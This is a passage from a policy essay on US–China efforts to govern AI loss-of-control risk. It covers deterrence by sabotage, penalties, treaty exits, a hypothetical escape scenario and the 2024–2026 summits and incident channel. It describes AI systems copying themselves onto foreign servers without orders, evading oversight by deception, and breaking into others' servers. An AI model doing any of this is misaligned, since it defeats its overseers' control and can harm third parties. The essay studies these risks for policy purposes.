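Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. In the worked game, the state that estimates the risk at 5% still gains 5 if sabotage fails. If sabotage succeeds, it gains nothing, the same as if it had held back, so it has nothing to lose by trying except the money it would waste. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on defences, and that rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods and push it towards safer ones.

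The threat may also be hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. So Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if laboratories' defences improve enough to keep out hackers and saboteurs, governments will have only missiles left and might fire them at the wrong data centre. They add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge sites, so MAIM could only buy time. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, since they want MAIM to last some years, until governments can set up an arrangement they can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

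### Threatening to punish an accident

Most of this debate concerns projects that a government chooses to run. An escape is different, because a threat works by changing a decision and nobody decided that the system should escape.

The threat could still affect decisions made before an escape. A government that expected punishment for an escape, whatever its cause, might insist on better safeguards before a laboratory ran the system. But it would also have a strong reason to hide any escape that happened. The Soviet government had such a reason to lie about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, because the truth would have exposed a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

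A sabotage regime would also make accidents harder to recognise. If the American and Chinese governments had announced that they might hack each other's AI projects, an escaped agent inside a Chinese data centre would look like the start of an American attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited sabotage could itself warn a rival that it had crossed a line. A stray agent would be mistaken for that warning. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a government should punish when a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace the saboteur. But a government under attack still has to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom.

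### Penalties short of sabotage

The simplest alternative is a pact that gives each side a benefit it would lose by breaking the pact. Fearon mentions that each superpower left the other's spy satellites alone partly because the other could shoot down its own in return. The Beijing signatories wanted countries that failed an audit to lose access to global markets. In the worked game, losing a benefit worth more than 5 would hold back the less worried state as well as a penalty of the same size.

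A government that wants to punish the other should withdraw some benefit other than safety cooperation, because both would be in more danger if it stopped warning the other about incidents. In 1980, for example, American naval officers kept their annual review with the Soviet Navy but gave up the banquets.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke describes a stronger version, in which the parties jointly hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Nobody has built such a system, so Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on sanctions and visa bans, and on disrupting a violator's AI development if those fail. A ban on letting systems escape requires much less of governments than that treaty does, so milder penalties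 might be enough.

Other strategists would reduce the need for threats by making countries harder to hurt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict through resilience without slowing American AI. Resilience would also help if an AI escaped, because a government that can protect its own networks has less reason to attack a careless foreign laboratory, but it would not make the laboratory more careful.

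A government may also be more willing to accept a pact if it knows how it can leave. Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on the computing power used for training. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limit. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the pact by two years or end it.

Any member could withdraw earlier because of "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the pact suddenly beginning to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken that long, so the members would have time to respond.

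The precedents are mixed. The United States used a similar withdrawal clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many governments still don't recognise its withdrawal. No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires only three months' notice, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it while remaining a member.

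In Fearon's model, a short duration makes a deal easier to reach because neither side gains much by holding out for better terms. The short duration also weakens the deal near its end. Finke warns that if developers expected the limit to lapse, they could use the remaining time to prepare for a race.

A loss-of-control red line might not need an end date. Finke thinks a limit on training needs one because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the limit could outlast the risk. A ban on systems that can replicate themselves would address the danger directly. Leaving would also be awkward because a government that left a pact against uncontrolled copying would in effect be announcing that it wanted to be free to allow it.

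### One escape, two responses

Suppose a laboratory in state A discovers that one of its AI systems has copied itself, without anyone ordering it to, onto rented servers in state B and a third country. The laboratory tells its government, which warns state B the same day.

If B has treated the red line as a deterrent threat, A has admitted to crossing it. B could sabotage the laboratory's data centre, but the copies are somewhere else, and the attack might destroy the records that show where they went. The engineers best able to trace the copies would be busy repairing their own machines. B might still sensibly want to stop the laboratory's next model, because a laboratory that has lost one system may lose another. But A would have been attacked for giving an honest warning, and it might retaliate.

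B could instead accept A's explanation and avoid a fight, but its threat would then lose force against deliberate releases too. Either way, A would know that its warning had put its laboratory at risk. Next time, A would probably try to recapture the copies quietly, and its ministers might prefer not to hear about the problem.

If the two states have a safety agreement, B asks for information that would help it find the copies, such as server addresses and data that identify the model's weights. Companies in B shut down the machines there, and A asks the third country to do the same. Officials from both sides then review the laboratory's safeguards in private. If the agreed safeguards were in place, A has not broken the agreement, and the two sides work out why the safeguards failed. A has a reason to report sooner next time, because its warning brought help.

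This depends on A gaining more from B's help than it loses by admitting the accident. Suppose A would lose 2 points by admitting it, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and 20 points from any penalty B imposed. Suppose also that B would discover a hidden escape three times in ten.

| What B punishes | Cost to A of reporting | Average cost to A of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Every escape | 22 | 6.6 |
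| Nothing | 2 | 0.6 |
| Only hiding an escape | 2 | 6.6 |

If B punishes every escape, A will report one only if B's help is worth more than about 15. If B punishes nothing, help worth 1.4 is enough, so A would report a dangerous escape but might hide a small one it could handle alone. The two sides need to learn from small escapes before a large one happens. If B punishes only concealment, A does better by reporting both kinds, even when it needs no help.

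The less likely B is to discover a hidden escape, the larger the penalty must be to make A report it. If B would discover only one in twenty, the penalty would have to be above 38. Odds that low are plausible, since Australia did not detect the Medicare breach on its own.

If B forgave every reported escape, A could save money on safeguards and apologise afterwards. So B should also punish A if the review finds that the agreed safeguards were missing. That punishment should be lighter than the one for concealment, or A would again do better to say nothing. B should treat a refusal to open the laboratory's records like concealment, because a government that had released the system on purpose would have to forge the records or withhold them. Hendrycks and Khoja take a similar view, saying that a rival that shrugs off demands for transparency has confirmed its hostile intentions.

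A would need similar rules at home, because its government can warn B only if the laboratory reports the escape. A company that expected the same fine whether it reported an escape or hid it would have little reason to report it.

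## What have governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have signed a ban on AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their overseers. The United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these commitments carries a penalty, and the two governments describe some of them differently.

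### Geneva, Seoul and Lima, 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit near San Francisco six months earlier. According to *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the agenda was the technology's risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". American officials said in Han's South China Morning Post article *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) that the meeting would not aim at particular results or end in a joint statement. They said each side would explain how it handled AI risks at home and what it meant by "risk" and "safety".

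Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Few of the Chinese officials would have been able to tell an American expert how Chinese laboratories test for self-copying. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China used the dialogue mainly to steady the wider relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks, while the Americans treated it as a matter of national security and technology. Both sides called the talks "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). The next official talks on AI came more than two years later.

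A week after Geneva, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met in Seoul and issued a statement that comes closer to the red lines than anything the United States and China have agreed between themselves. They said severe risks could come from AI systems that evade human oversight, for example by deception, or that replicate without explicit human approval. They did not prohibit either, but promised to work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. The United States signed the Seoul statement but refused to sign the Paris one, while China signed only the Paris statement.

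In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This was the first limit on the use of AI that the two presidents had endorsed together, and it was easy to accept because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. They did not say how anyone would verify compliance or how much human control was enough. Even the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system might comply, because officers in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch. The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to an AI agent that escapes from a company's laboratory.

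### Beijing, May 2026

Before President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the website Aesop Academy (2026) listed three dangers that a new AI forum was supposed to address: unpredictable behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open models by non-state groups. The first is close to loss of control. Neither government repeated the list in its published account of the summit.

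The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), describes sales of aircraft, beef and soybeans, and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Four days after the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

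Trade negotiators took charge of preparing the talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is practical because the trade teams already meet often and communicate reliably, but it would probably pull the discussion towards trade matters such as export controls. The danger for a safety agreement is that officials who also negotiate tariffs may treat precautions as one more thing to trade, which Sheehan warned against.

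Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement gives governments "a channel rather than a process" unless each has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks. China treated the meeting as a round of economic and trade consultations, which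 Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive.

China accepted during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Each government published its own version of the result. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

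| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
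| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two versions agree on almost everything of substance, which is good evidence that officials negotiated the wording together. The most visible difference is that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. Researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, and no system of that kind has had an incident. On Trump's usage, the channel covers any AI system. An official deciding at short notice whether to send a warning should not have to work out which meaning applies.

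Neither text mentions loss of control, human control, replication or deception. When Chinese leaders described the agreement, they stressed the risk of people misusing AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries could together guard against "misuse or malicious use", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi used similar terms afterwards in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi also pressed for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The agreed sentence about exchanging views is compatible with both positions.

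The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Working-level contact is part of why the 1972 naval agreement lasted.

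### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has said publicly which incidents call for a warning. Berkowitz (2026) noted this the day after the summit in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and it was still true in mid-November. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning (cited in EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

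A threshold for these warnings is hard to set. One based on damage would miss an agent that entered a foreign ministry's network and took nothing, though the ministry would see that as espionage. If the threshold covered every unauthorised action by an agent, officials could receive hundreds of notices a month and stop reading them. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, which leaves the judgement to the government with the most reason to play an incident down. A rule requiring a warning whenever an agent entered a computer in the other country without permission would be easier to apply, because no one would have to estimate the harm.

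Neither government has said who would staff the channel. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated it with trade officials, but an alert about an escaped AI system needs to reach people who can shut down servers within hours.

The most important gap is the lack of a duty to act. The governments agreed to establish a means of communication, but the published texts do not oblige either of them to use it. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement does contain such a duty. Nothing published about the AI channel commits the sender to help trace the system, or the receiver to refrain from retaliating while the sender does so.

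These gaps may close, since the governments had announced the channel only two months earlier, and Bessent still described it in November as something they were setting up. Before the first of these talks, AI Safety China collected the views of a Tsinghua University scholar, who suggested starting with shared terminology and joint exercises on imagined incidents and thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic. An exercise would be an easy way to find out whether the two sides would classify the same event in the same way. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, expects cooperation to begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

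### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the next stage of their dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstanding. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority over decisions among the subjects.

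Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a list of the guardrails, so the phrase could mean anything from a ban on certain systems to the incident channel they already had. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he did not go into definitions. The same day, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

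The Chinese account attributes the call to keep AI under human control to Xi alone and does not present it as an agreement with Trump. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the Russian edition of the official readout, reports that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. A few paragraphs earlier, it says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Chinese officials choose such phrases carefully, so the difference probably means that Trump had not endorsed Xi's statement.

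Bessent gave the fullest account of an agreement in a CNBC interview on 20 November (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He added that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

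The broad version, covering any military decision, would apply to a drone that picks its own target, while the narrow version, covering major operations, would forbid only a machine that starts a campaign by itself. Governments that want autonomous drones could accept the narrow version without giving them up. Until governments publish a text, the narrow version is the safer reading, because Bessent returned to it when he summed up.

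Even the broad version is a rule for commanders and does not limit what AI systems can do. The American analyst whose chatbot misdescribed a Chinese cargo ship would have complied with it. The rule also does not cover agents that act on their own outside military operations, as the ones in the summer's incidents did. It still has some value as a safety measure. An army that keeps a person in the decision protects itself from its own machines' errors, so it has reason to keep the rule whether or not the other side does.

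The governments had also promised another exchange on AI for November. As of 17 November they had not announced a separate date, and neither seems to have reported holding one since. The presidents' meeting may have counted as the exchange, because Yonhap had interpreted the September text that way and Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, a conversation of about an hour between the two presidents replaced a session in which specialists could have worked on thresholds.

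Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be the main issues left to settle there, and did not mention AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls also remained open after Shenzhen.

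### The United Nations and the end-2026 target

The United Nations has created a forum to discuss AI but has not started to negotiate limits on it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution asks the panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may describe the danger of a system that escapes control but may not tell governments to ban such systems. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

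American opposition makes a stronger mandate unlikely for now. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and Trump took the same position in Shenzhen. China is generally more supportive of UN rules but has not proposed a text on replication or deception either. Its vice-president, Han Zheng, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that governments should take a "people-centered approach" and develop AI for good.

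The Global Call for AI Red Lines set the end of 2026 as its deadline. Its organisers would have accepted, at a minimum, a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement. With less than four weeks left, neither seems to exist. The Washington texts fall short of that minimum because the two governments agreed to exchange views but did not open negotiations on limits. The Miami summit is a last chance to meet the deadline, but an agreement there would be a surprise because its host has spent the autumn arguing against global rules.

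The campaign may have had an effect even though it missed its deadline. The first new US–China measures on AI since 2024 coincided with the summer's incidents and the public alarm of September 2026, and the campaign may have helped create that alarm. But the measures look more like the hotline proposals of security experts than like the campaign's red lines.

### Agreement, threat or neither?

Nothing in the record resembles a deterrent threat over loss of control. Neither government has named an AI behaviour it would punish. The chip restrictions hurt China and were pointedly timed, but Washington did not offer to lift them if Chinese laboratories met a safety standard. Bessent defended the American lead in AI as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also said competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

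Xiao Qian advised governments to avoid new technology curbs just before they talk. Washington ignored this advice when it imposed the restrictions, but the presidents still met, in a friendly mood. So China was willing to keep safety talks apart from the chip dispute, at least when its leader was the host. It is harder to say whether Chinese specialists will be as willing to discuss their models' weaknesses with US officials, and the lack of a reported November session is not reassuring.

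The two sides agreed to warn each other and stay in contact, and these measures are a kind of safety agreement. They apply equally to both governments, impose no limits on their AI industries, and address the risk that one country will mistake the other's accident for an attack. They take the form of confidence-building measures and are less extensive than the ones the Soviet Union and the United States had by 1972.

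A less flattering explanation is that both governments doubted any deal would hold. A dialogue, an unstaffed line and undefined guardrails fit the vague results Fearon expects in that case, and they gave both leaders something to announce beside the tariff cuts. A government that took the shared danger seriously would be expected to name the responsible agency next, define an incident and require its own companies to report incidents. This work is tedious and burdensome, so doing it would be much better evidence of concern than another summit statement.

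Critics of the talks object that a discussion that sets no limits is not a red line. By the definitions that campaigners use, they are right, since the talks from Geneva to Shenzhen have not prohibited any system. People who favour gradual diplomacy can answer that the 1972 naval agreement took four years to reach, and that each side had to learn what the other feared before they could write rules. But in the 28 months between Geneva and Washington, AI models went from copying themselves in contrived tests to breaking into other people's servers without orders. At the pace of the naval talks, developers would replace these systems long before negotiators agreed on what counts as an incident.
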